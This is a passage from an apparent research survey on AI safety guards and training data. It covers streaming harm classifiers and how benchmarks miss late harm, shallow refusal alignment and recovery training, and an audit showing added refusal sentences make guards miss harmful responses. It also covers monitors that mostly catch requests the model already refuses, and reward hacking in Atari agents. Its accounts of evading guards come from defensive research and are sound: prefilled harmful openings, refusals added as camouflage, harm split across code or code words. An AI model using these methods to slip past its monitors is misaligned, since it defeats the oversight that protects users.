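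The weights come from the probe's own scores, so early in training a position that scores high by chance can get most of the weight. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that weights all positions equally until the scores have spread out. The report compares the methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Averaged over three test sets, the method of Cunningham and colleagues raised AUC from 0.923 with equal weights to 0.948. Ant Group's version also gave 0.948, so delaying the weighting added almost nothing.

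Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the Qwen Team's guard, is trained instead on labels that mark where a response first becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes two tests for finding this point. In the first, several language models continue each prefix of an unsafe response, and the whole-response guard classifies the results. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, another model judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The response's label applies from the first token at which both tests indicate harm, and all earlier tokens are labeled safe.

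In the example, almost every continuation of "but if you insist, start by" would be harmful, so the prefix would pass the 85% test. The second judge would label it safe because it contains no instruction yet. The guard therefore learns to keep its score low until the instruction appears, even after words that almost always lead to harm. That may be too late because, as *SentGuard* (2026) notes, a service cannot withdraw text it has already shown the user. The SentGuard system holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it, which reduces exposure but adds a delay.

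The second judge is needed because some models will continue almost any opening harmfully, and their continuations would otherwise make harmless words look dangerous. But the boundary still depends on which models write the continuations and which one judges them, and misplacing it mislabels every token between the true boundary and the chosen one.

### The streaming content monitor

Li and colleagues built the streaming content monitor, released in June 2025, to learn from both response-level and token-level labels. Their dataset, FineHarm, has about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, 12,837 of them with harmful responses. A language model labelled each sentence of each response. Software then marked content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful tokens if they appeared in a harmful sentence.

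During training, one part of the monitor scores each token and another scores the whole response from its last token. Training adds a penalty when the monitor rates the response harmful but rates none of its tokens harmful. After training, the monitor runs without the whole-response part and stops a response once it has counted four harmful tokens.

The three sizes of the monitor reached macro F1 scores of 95.6, 97.9 and 97.5, about as high as the whole-response classifiers scored and much higher than those classifiers scored on prefixes. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful response after processing only 18% of it.

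Stopping points varied widely around this average. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. If the stops in those two groups fell around the middle of their ranges, the remaining fifth came nearly halfway through the response on average. The harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so a stop at 18% leaves about 75 words visible, enough for the first step of a recipe. The monitor must read harmless responses to the end.

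The early stops also reflect the data. Li and colleagues found that harmful words were spread fairly evenly through the responses, and concluded that a model was unlikely to succeed by memorising positions. But we would also expect an even spread if most harmful responses became harmful near the beginning and stayed harmful to the end. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes existing safety datasets this way, with few examples of harm after a long safe opening.

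Ant Group's researchers also inspected FineHarm's token labels by hand and found many errors. The labelling method makes some errors likely. For example, the language model would label the whole sentence about the neighbour's post harmful, and the software would then mark "neighbour", "post" and "illegal" as harmful tokens. A monitor trained on such labels can learn to react to the topic before any instruction appears.

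### Guards that nobody built for prefixes

Some guards may not need special training to judge unfinished responses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (October 2026), Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues tested five guards that they had fine-tuned only on finished responses. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and got 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. A language model judged 3.7% of the responses harmful. The researchers then showed each guard the first 10% of a response, the first 20% and so on.

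Given only the first 30% of a response, the guards reached about 85–95% of the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) they achieved with the full response. AUPRC is 1 for a guard that scores every harmful response above every harmless one, and about 0.04 on this data for a guard that scores at random.

Four of the five guards reached 55–72% of their full-response AUPRC from the prompt alone, so much of their performance on cut-off responses came from the prompt. Llama Guard 3 is a better test of what the start of a response adds, because its AUPRC was only 0.05 with the prompt alone. It rose to about 0.78 with the first 30% of the response and 0.885 with the full response. The prompt is also a limited guide to whether a response will be harmful, because models respond to it differently. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all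 seven.

These results look much better than the false-alarm rates that Li and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different things. Mishra and colleagues evaluated each prefix length separately, and AUPRC depends only on how a guard ranks responses, not on its threshold. A live guard scores the same response many times, and a single alarm may end it. The final length of a response isn't known while it is being generated, so a live guard also can't be set to check at 30%. Mishra and colleagues did not run a guard that stops responses, so they cannot report how many harmless ones it would block. They add that an attacker who knew the checkpoints could delay the harmful part until after one.

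Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *NExT-Guard* that whole-response guards already track risk token by token in their internal activations. They built a streaming guard from those activations without token labels. Its average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, compared with 77.0 for the best earlier streaming guard. But the whole lead came from one set, and the new guard did worse on another.

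### Can benchmarks reveal harm that appears late?

The Qwen Team tested its streaming guard on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the first token the guard flagged was in that sentence. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes StreamGuard, a guard that forecasts harm from sampled continuations. The paper used the same responses and noted that the marked sentence was the response's first sentence in 91% of cases.

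A rule that flagged the first token of every response would land in the right sentence 91% of the time and beat the guard. The rule would lose no points for false alarms because the test contains no harmless responses. Only about 73 of the 813 responses test whether a guard can let harmless text through and then flag the harmful text that follows. The Qwen Team also tested the guard on 569 samples in which a model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The guard flagged unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of these, which the team attributes to the informal, unstructured style of the reasoning.

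Fang and colleagues measured timing more directly by having people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses, then comparing the first marked token with the point at which each guard stopped the response. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the streaming content monitor both tended to stop too early. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the guards reacting to keywords, which fits the way FineHarm labels words. But stopping before the first explicit instruction can be correct. A guard that stopped at "but if you insist, start by" would count as too early in this comparison, even though it had correctly predicted what came next. To distinguish prediction from a reaction to keywords, a test needs to include harmless responses with similar openings.

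Ant Group built such a test, SingStreamBench. Some of its responses give background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part. Others answer several innocent questions before a harmful one, or start with the same safe opening as a harmful response and then continue safely. The main set has 210 human-checked samples, and a larger set has 2,428. The four versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream in the comparison had token-level AUCs of about 0.95 on FineHarm, 0.87–0.89 on SingStreamBench's main set, and 0.83–0.85 on the larger set.

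The drop suggests that the older tests missed a real weakness. The size of that weakness is less certain because Ant Group assembled the examples of late harm artificially, and there may be more or less warning when a model drifts into harm by itself. Natural examples are hard to collect from a service with a streaming guard.

### Length limits in safety tests

Safety tests also cut responses off, often by limiting how many tokens the model may generate. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of 510 harmful behaviours for comparing attacks on models, showed that this limit affects how often attacks appear to succeed. The 2025 paper found that researchers still had no common standard, and recommended letting the model finish its response and judging all of it.

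Short limits are still in use. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) limited one model to 300 new tokens and another to 500. The average harmful response in FineHarm is 416 words long, which is probably more than 500 tokens.

A fixed token limit, like the turn and step limits described earlier, need not bias the results, but scoring unfinished responses as safe does. Suppose two models each give a harmful guide in 40% of runs, but one of them always begins with a 350-token warning. Under a 300-token limit, the measured rate would be 40% for the first model and zero for the second, because the second model's responses would be cut off before the guide began.

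Longer responses can distort results in the other direction. Sharma and colleagues graded attacks by how many expected details appeared in the output. Some participants scored well by getting the model to write very long responses, many of which contained technical detail of little use to an attacker.

The effect of a length limit also depends on how the test defines success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had an apparent success rate of 100% when the test checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model evaluated the answers. A short limit would hardly change the first figure, because refusal phrases usually come at the start. It could lower the second, because the evaluation could not count text that the model never produced.

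### Classifiers with short input windows

A classifier can also miss part of a complete record because its input window is too short. Li and colleagues trained their monitor on inputs of at most 4,096 tokens, but an agent's transcript can be many times longer. Suppose an agent opens a confidential customer file at step 5 and emails its contents to a stranger at step 200. If the window covers only the first steps or only the latest ones, it includes either the file access or the email but not both, and each can look harmless alone.

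This transcript still exists in full, unlike a stopped response, so a developer can score it again with a longer window. But training on short windows brings back the labelling problem. If the developer labels the whole transcript harmful and then cuts it into pieces, most pieces will be labelled harmful but contain nothing harmful.

The available measurements come from texts much shorter than agent transcripts. *GenTel-Safe* (2024) tested detectors of attacks on language models with input limits of 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens. Some detectors got worse between 128 and 256 tokens, most improved markedly at 384, and little changed at 512. The paper attributes this pattern to most of the attacks fitting within 384 tokens. The results support using an input limit long enough to hold the whole attack, but they don't show what limit agent transcripts would need.

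Anthropic's tests offer indirect evidence on harm spread across a record. Its older system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the output, so neither saw the whole exchange. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the model use innocent code words for chemicals. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the output together with the prompt. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The systems also protected different models, though the researchers doubt this mattered much.

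## What do refusals hide from models and safety classifiers?

When a model refuses a harmful request, it gives a complete, harmless response instead of a harmful one. Records full of refusals contain hardly any harmful answers that the model starts and then breaks off, so a model trained on them gets little practice at stopping partway. They also contain hardly any responses that combine a refusal with harmful content, so a guard model trained on them can learn to treat refusal language as proof of safety.

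### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. They called this shallow safety alignment. They compared the next-token predictions of safety-trained models and their base versions at each position in the same harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

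A model like this can still pass an ordinary safety test. If h is a harmful answer to the request x, and h₁ is its first token, then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. A test that sends harmful requests and reads the answers will then find no harm, because the model refuses before the second factor has any effect.

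Qi and colleagues found that the opening words of a response strongly affect whether a model goes on to give a harmful answer. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of their 330 harmful requests. When they started its response with the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words, because the model mostly continued refusing. The safety-trained version almost never gave a harmful answer on its own. But when they started its response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully in 42% of cases, and this rose to 57% with the first 40 tokens.

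They attribute this to missing examples. People who write example answers for training don't naturally write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for responses it generates itself. Once it starts nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings, so training can't penalise what would have followed them. This is a loss of overlap, as in the agent example, where the improved monitor left no harm in the log.

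Models also learn little from refusals beyond the opening words. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a response has begun as a refusal, even a base model predicts the rest well, and training changes little where a model's predictions are already right. They prove that this makes safety training shallow if the base model is nearly certain of every later token. In their measurements on two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the proof describes an idealised case.

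### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing cases by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", each made up of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They built these from 256 sets of request, harmful answer and refusal, taking the harmful answers from a copy of the model whose safety training they had undone. Half the time they left out the harmful beginning, and otherwise they varied its length at random between 1 and 100 tokens. To preserve the model's helpfulness, they also trained it on ordinary instructions.

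After this training, the model continued a 40-token harmful beginning in 4.5% of cases, down from 57%. On the same requests, an attack that adds computer-optimised text to the prompt succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model became slightly less helpful, with its win rate against an older model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, anyone able to fine-tune the model on harmful examples could still undo much of its safety training.

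The examples all had the harmful text at the start of the response. Lyu and colleagues tested harmful text that appears later, comparing three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat using 50-token harmful passages.

| Further training | Harmful responses, passage at the start | Harmful responses, passage later on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery from harmful beginnings | 9% | 22% |
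| Recovery from harmful passages throughout the response | 11% | 3% |

Recovery from harmful beginnings therefore carried over only partly to later positions. Training on a wider range of positions closed most of that gap, with little loss in performance at the start.

Models recover less often from longer harmful beginnings. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested models with harmful beginnings of up to thousands of tokens. At 500 tokens, models with recovery training refused to continue in about 40% of cases, while ordinary models hardly ever refused. The researchers concluded that deeper training just moves the point of failure further into the response. Qi and colleagues trained on beginnings of at most 100 tokens, so 500 is far outside the range of their examples. The 40% may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues looked for stock refusal phrases in the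 next 50 tokens and would have missed refusals that were worded differently or came later.

Like the Qwen Team, Zhang and colleagues could not rely on strong models to write the harmful text they needed, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to produce it. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens.

The models' activations seemed to contain a signal of harm even when the models continued a harmful response. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and trained a linear probe on the model's activations there. The probe stopped nearly all the harmful continuations at lengths of up to 2,500 tokens, although its training data covered only the first 500 tokens of each response. In this test, the probe generalized to unfamiliar lengths much better than the model's own refusals did.

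Work in 2026 continued to extend the effect of safety training further into responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces harder material in stages and measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with the baseline method and 9.0 with staged training, though those tokens are still early in a long answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the safety alignment of current models as shallow. Its method keeps the intervention early but has the model assess the request and record a decision before it answers, so that safety no longer depends on the opening words of a refusal.

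### Unsafe reasoning before a refusal

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so harmful text can also come before a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that holding one piece of reasoning fixed made whether the model refused or complied much less variable, which suggests that the model partly decides while reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), cites studies in which the reasoning was safe less often than the final answer.

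A model may work out most of a poison recipe in its reasoning and then decline to share it. If the provider logs only the final answer, the detector's training set gains a harmless refusal but not the recipe. If the provider logs everything but labels the whole record by its answer, the recipe enters the training set as harmless. Many safety classifiers were trained on little reasoning at all. According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), tools trained on questions and answers have difficulty moderating reasoning.

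*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a form of recovery training that also starts inside the reasoning. The method inserts a flawed opening into the model's reasoning and rewards the model for correcting course. It pairs harmful requests with unsafe reasoning and harmless requests with overcautious reasoning, so a model can't get the full reward by always refusing. The safety gains carried over to ordinary prompts with no inserted reasoning.

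### Refusals in guard training data

For a guard model, a refusal is the standard example of a harmless response to a harmful request. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, August 2026) audits two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, by counting how often each kind of response to a harmful prompt had each label.

| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
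|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

Every refusal in WildGuardMix is labelled harmless, as are all but 114 (0.6%) of the 19,750 refusals in GR-Train. These labels may well be right, since most refusals are harmless, but they let a guard match most response labels in either dataset without judging the content. A rule that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would agree with 89% of the response labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

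The empty cell in WildGuardMix probably comes from how the team built the set. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) sent each prompt to several models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the responses for refusal and harm, and the team re-sorted any that had not turned out as intended. They also had GPT-4 write harder cases, many of them answers that complied but added warnings. A model told to refuse is unlikely to include harmful instructions, and a model told to comply is unlikely to refuse, so this method would rarely produce a refusal that also contains harmful instructions.

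Another training set, Aegis2, initially had too few refusals because its responses came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early model that complied with many harmful requests (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *Aegis2.0*). To balance the set, the researchers used Gemma-2-27B to write 5,200 safe responses, which make up 30% of the set's prompt-response pairs. Some are direct refusals, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation to a safer topic.

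Ghosh and colleagues also label refusals safe as a rule, so these additions make the harmless responses more varied but do not supply the missing combination of refusal and harm. A guard that relied only on stock refusals to identify harmless responses would misclassify many of the additions, so training on them encourages the guard to learn other signs of safety.

### The refusal-cue audit

Feng and colleagues then tested whether guards had learned to rely on refusal language. They added a short refusal to each harmful response in two test sets, 282 from WildGuardTest and 394 from Aegis2 Test, and changed nothing else. They used three refusal sentences and, as controls, three sentences that refused nothing, such as an unrelated fact. A response counted as newly missed if a guard flagged the original but passed at least one of the three altered versions. The table gives the results for nine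 guards on WildGuardTest, with the sentence added at the start of the response.

| Guard | Training data | Newly missed, refusal added | Newly missed, control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
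| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Adding refusals made WildGuard miss about 106 harmful responses it had caught before, while adding control sentences made it miss two. The percentages are shares of all harmful responses, including those the guard missed without any added text. WildGuard caught only 67% of the harmful responses when they were unaltered, so the refusals hid more than half of those it had caught. On Aegis2 Test, the refusals made it miss another 55% of all harmful responses.

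The controls matter because any extra sentence can change a borderline verdict. Refusals had little more effect than the controls on the two guards trained on Aegis2 data. In the other guards, the effect of refusals was not confined to the start of the response, unlike shallow alignment in text-generating models.

Five of these guards give a separate verdict on whether the response is a refusal. When an added refusal changed a guard's verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal verdict also changed in only 19% to 66% of cases, depending on the guard. In the remaining cases, the added refusal made the text seem harmless without changing the guard's verdict on whether the model had refused, so the guards were not simply mistaking the altered responses for refusals.

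The ranking fits the idea that the training data caused the weakness, but this is only a correlation, since the guards also differ in base model, size, labelling and training method. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard newly missed 6 to 7 percentage points more on average. Size can't explain all the differences, because the 8B GuardReasoner did much worse than the Aegis2 guard of the same size, and the 4B Aegis2 guard had the lowest rate of all. But the 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard came close to the Aegis2 guards on this test, and only their developers know what data they were trained on.

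Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of a guard, one with the 5,200 added responses and one without, but compared only their ordinary accuracy. The additions raised the F1 score on one set of responses from 0.847 to 0.883 and lowered it on another from 0.771 to 0.757. Repeating the audit on those two guards would be a much better test of whether varied safe responses prevent the shortcut.

### Repairing the guards

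Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from the seven guards that had not been trained on Aegis2 data. They kept each guard's weights fixed and searched for a small group of attention heads and neurons that produced the error. The search tried to divide these components so that the ones kept produced the guard's correct verdicts and the ones removed produced its mistaken verdicts. For most guards, it used 300 harmful responses that the guard had missed because of an added refusal, and 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals. The researchers then permanently switched off the components marked for removal, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

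The mean rate of new misses fell from 16.4% to 3.4% on WildGuardTest and from 20.4% to 4.1% on Aegis2 Test. On BeaverTails, which was not used in the repair, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. WildGuard improved most, from 37.7% to 2.9% on its own test set, while the two GuardReasoner models still had new-miss rates of 11.7% and 8.5%.

The repair had mild side effects. On WildGuardTest, the repaired guards caught an average of 77% of the unaltered harmful responses, up from 72%. Their mean F1 score hardly changed, which implies somewhat more false alarms. The five guards with a refusal verdict recognised 96.9% of genuine refusals, down from 98.9%.

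The reported tests of the repaired guards used the same three refusal sentences as the repair. They show that the repair works on other data and at other positions in the response, but not whether it works on other ways of refusing. The method also needs examples of the error, so it can only fix weaknesses that someone has already noticed.

### How often do refusal and harm occur together?

The audit combined refusals and harmful content artificially, but models also produce similar mixtures on their own. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, found that nine of 18 frontier models gave some responses that combined a risk warning with substantive content. A warning is weaker than a refusal, and these responses ranged from a full protocol with a disclaimer to harmless information on a neighbouring topic, so the finding does not show how often such mixtures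 are dangerous.

When a response contains both a refusal and harmful content, labelling it only "refused" or "harmful" can hide the mixture. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) avoids this by giving each response separate labels for refusal and for useful harmful content, both of which can be positive. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) uses a single label but counts a disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. Neither rule treats a harmful answer as harmless just because it contains a refusal.

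Labelling rules help only if the labeller follows them, and the labeller is often a language model that an apology can sway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two responses was safer when the only difference was an added apology. Nine tended to choose the apologetic version, GPT-4 Turbo almost every time, and one tended to choose the other. In more realistic comparisons between two different responses, the apology shifted the results by at most 15 percentage points. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. If a team labels its data with a model that has this bias, some harmful refusals will enter the training set as harmless, and a guard or reward model could learn the same bias.

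Judge models can also refuse to label cases. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge model declined to label 34 of 800 cases, and a human labelled them instead. Because a safety filter had picked out those cases, dropping them would have left labels missing mainly for the material that looked most dangerous. This would have been informative missingness in the labels, even though every response was recorded.

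### Guards that catch what the model already refuses

Refusals can also make guards that check requests look better than they are. Developers usually report the share of harmful requests a guard catches, without separating those the model would have answered from those it would have refused. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured the two groups separately. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness and sent every version to Gemma-4-31B eight times. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once.

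All seven monitors that Karne tested caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones. At the middle level of explicitness, for example, Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of all requests, but it caught 83% of the 576 that the model refused and only 35% of the 71 that the model answered. The overall figure mostly reflects requests that the model refused, for which the operator didn't need a guard.

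Karne attributes the overlap to how requests are worded. The model and the guards both judged a request partly by how openly it stated its aim, so they tended to miss the same harmful ones. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at every level of explicitness. The guard then caught 89% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, up from 24%. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful, the usual remedy for false alarms, worked less well. It led the guard to discount indirect phrasing, and its gains on other test sets disappeared.

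## What do reward models miss when unsafe episodes are stopped or discarded?

A reward model influences its own future training data. Its scores change how the model in training (the policy) behaves, and developers then collect new examples from the changed policy. If the scores make the policy less harmful, the next batch contains fewer harmful examples.

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 responses in each round of training. At first 2% are harmful, which gives 200 harmful examples. After some training the rate falls to 0.02%, and the next 10,000 responses contain about two. The developer would have to label a million responses to collect another 200. These two also differ from the first 200, because training has mostly removed the kinds of harm that the reward model recognised. They are probably harmful in ways that the reward model scores well, so it will label them harmless if the developer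 uses it to save money on labelling.

### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

The Atari experiment by Saunders and colleagues is an early demonstration of the problem. The classifier that took over from the human overseer stopped every catastrophe in Pong and in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. The Pong classifier even blocked an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is less surprising given that a catastrophe in Pong depends only on the paddle's position and looks much the same whichever agent causes it.

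Road Runner was a harder case, in which a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. The agent could earn more points on that level than on the second, and dying at the right moment made the game repeat part of it, so the reward encouraged dying. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this and kept deaths rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way. It moved along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and stayed there until its pursuer, the Coyote, killed it. Deaths rose to almost 0.005 per frame, the rate for an agent with no overseer.

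The researchers suspected that the blocker failed in this position because the position looked unlike the training examples, but wrong labels were part of the cause. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker without adding any examples, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong labels from that of the missing situations.

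Saunders and colleagues also estimated how much human time a blocker needs:

C = t × ρ × N

The total labelling time is C = t × ρ × N, where t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the blocker has to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was 15,936 seconds, or about four and a half hours. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and ρ rose to about 100,000. An overseer who started with that trained agent would need 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days, to see the same 120 catastrophes.

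An obvious answer is to collect the examples early, while the agent is still clumsy. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that explore aggressively at the start, or that deliberately seek out catastrophes. This makes examples quick to collect, but most of them will be beginner's mistakes. An overseer who watched only the first few hours of Road Runner would probably never have seen the trick with the corner. Saunders and colleagues therefore also suggested further rounds of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

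### How agents forget catastrophes

An agent can also forget a harm that it has stopped causing. Saunders and colleagues tested agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but had no blocker to prevent them. The catastrophe rate fell, but never to zero. To find out why, they examined a Pong agent that had mastered the game with a blocker in place but still attempted about 12 catastrophes per 1,000 episodes. The rate fell to three when they switched off further learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always choose its most likely action. While learning continued, the agent's probability of a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%.

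*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) explains how an agent can return to dangerous actions as its training data changes. It studies deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and learn from a store of recent experience. As the agent improves, new, uneventful experience replaces the old catastrophes in the store. Nothing then keeps the estimates for dangerous actions low, so the agent may start taking those actions again. Keeping every past experience only slows this process, because the catastrophes become a vanishing share of the data.

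Their remedy, first released in 2016, adds a second network called a fear model. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the software saves the last few states before it in a permanent danger store, and saves earlier states in a safe store. The fear model learns to tell the two apart, drawing half of its examples from each store. Its output F, between 0 and 1, then lowers the target that the main network learns:

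target = reward + best estimated value of the next state − λ × F(next state)

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. In a simple test, the agent earned more reward the higher it climbed a hill, but died if it went over the edge. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stay safe, but later began always walking towards the edge. All the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Results on Atari games were more mixed. The fear model raised the score in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but of the two, it reduced deaths only in Asteroids.

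Drawing half the examples from the danger store inflates the risk scores. If one state in 1,000 is a danger state, the formula for selection on the outcome shows that balancing the stores multiplies the odds of danger by 999, so a state with a true risk of 1% gets a score of about 91%. That may be acceptable for a penalty meant to keep an agent far from danger, but an operator who read the score as a probability would badly overestimate the risk.

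The fear model also needs some catastrophes to learn from, and a perfect blocker would prevent them all. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) use the human's blocking decisions instead. Their agent learns a model of its environment and simulates several steps ahead before acting. A group of learned blockers, trained on the human's decisions, scores the simulated states, and a planner chooses a different action if the risk is too high. Like Lipton and colleagues, they store safe and unsafe experience separately so that the unsafe experience isn't lost. On five simulated control tasks, the method caused fewer catastrophes than the alternatives, including an adapted version of Saunders and colleagues' method. However, the agent learns its environment model from its own experience, so the simulations are least reliable in states it has never visited.

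### Episodes that end and episodes that someone stops

Stopped episodes can also distort the values an agent learns from the episodes it keeps. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Many methods update their estimate of this value after each step, moving the old state's estimate towards a target that combines the reward just received with the current estimate for the new state.

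Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out a common mistake in this calculation. If an episode truly ended, no more reward can follow, and the target is the last reward alone. If a time limit interrupted it, more reward would have followed, so the target should still include the estimate for the new state:

target = r, if the episode truly ended

target = r + γ × v(next state), otherwise

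Here r is the reward, v is the estimated value, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for opening a confidential file that it needs for a task. In the next step it always emails the file to a stranger, which loses 10 points and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, the state after opening the file has a value of −10. The state before it has a value of 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8, so the agent should leave the file alone. Suppose also that a time limit interrupts nine in ten runs just after the agent opens the file. If the software treats those interruptions as true endings, their target is 1, and the average over all runs is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. This makes opening the file look slightly worthwhile, whereas the correct rule gives −8 for every run.

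Pardo and colleagues tested the correct rule on simulated robots, among other tasks. A one-legged robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. They note that the same rule applies to any early stop that the environment did not cause. Stops by a safety monitor are one example, and they are still common. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that rejects experiences likely to teach it to exploit its reward and resets the episode after each rejection.

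The rule can fill in a missing ending only if the agent has learned a good estimate from other runs. If a monitor stops every run right after the agent opens the file, overlap is lost again, and the agent never learns that the next state is worth −10. If its estimate starts at zero and stays there, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the same as if the episode had ended. The estimate can also be wrong if the monitor reacts to signs missing from the agent's record. For example, if the monitor lets through only emails with a 2-point penalty, the agent will learn a value of −2 for the state after opening the file and −0.8 for the state before it.

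However, a stop is a true ending if the monitor will always be there. Pardo and colleagues likewise treat a time limit as an ending only when it is part of the task, and they then tell the agent how much time remains. So a developer has to decide whether the values should describe the agent alone or the agent with its monitor, as with the 5% and 1% harm rates in the earlier monitor example.

### Answers that run past the length limit

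Reinforcement learning for language models often works without a value function. In GRPO, a widely used method, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Without an estimate of how a response that hits the length limit would have continued, the developer has to choose another way to treat it.

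*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that penalizing every cut-off response in mathematics training added noise, because sound reasoning lost points just for being long. Masking these responses, so that they had no effect on training, raised the score on the AIME 2024 competition from 30 to 36. After another improvement brought the score to 38, the researchers added a gradual penalty for length and reached 41. That penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480.

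Later work found that masking helps only in some settings. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) reports clear gains at a limit of 8,000 tokens, where many of the cut-off responses contained sensible reasoning that was still in progress. At 20,000 tokens the gains were much smaller, and the cut-off responses were more often repetitive text that would never have ended. In the setting *VL Norm* (2025) tested, masking brought no benefit and produced the longest responses, probably because overlong responses no longer received a penalty.

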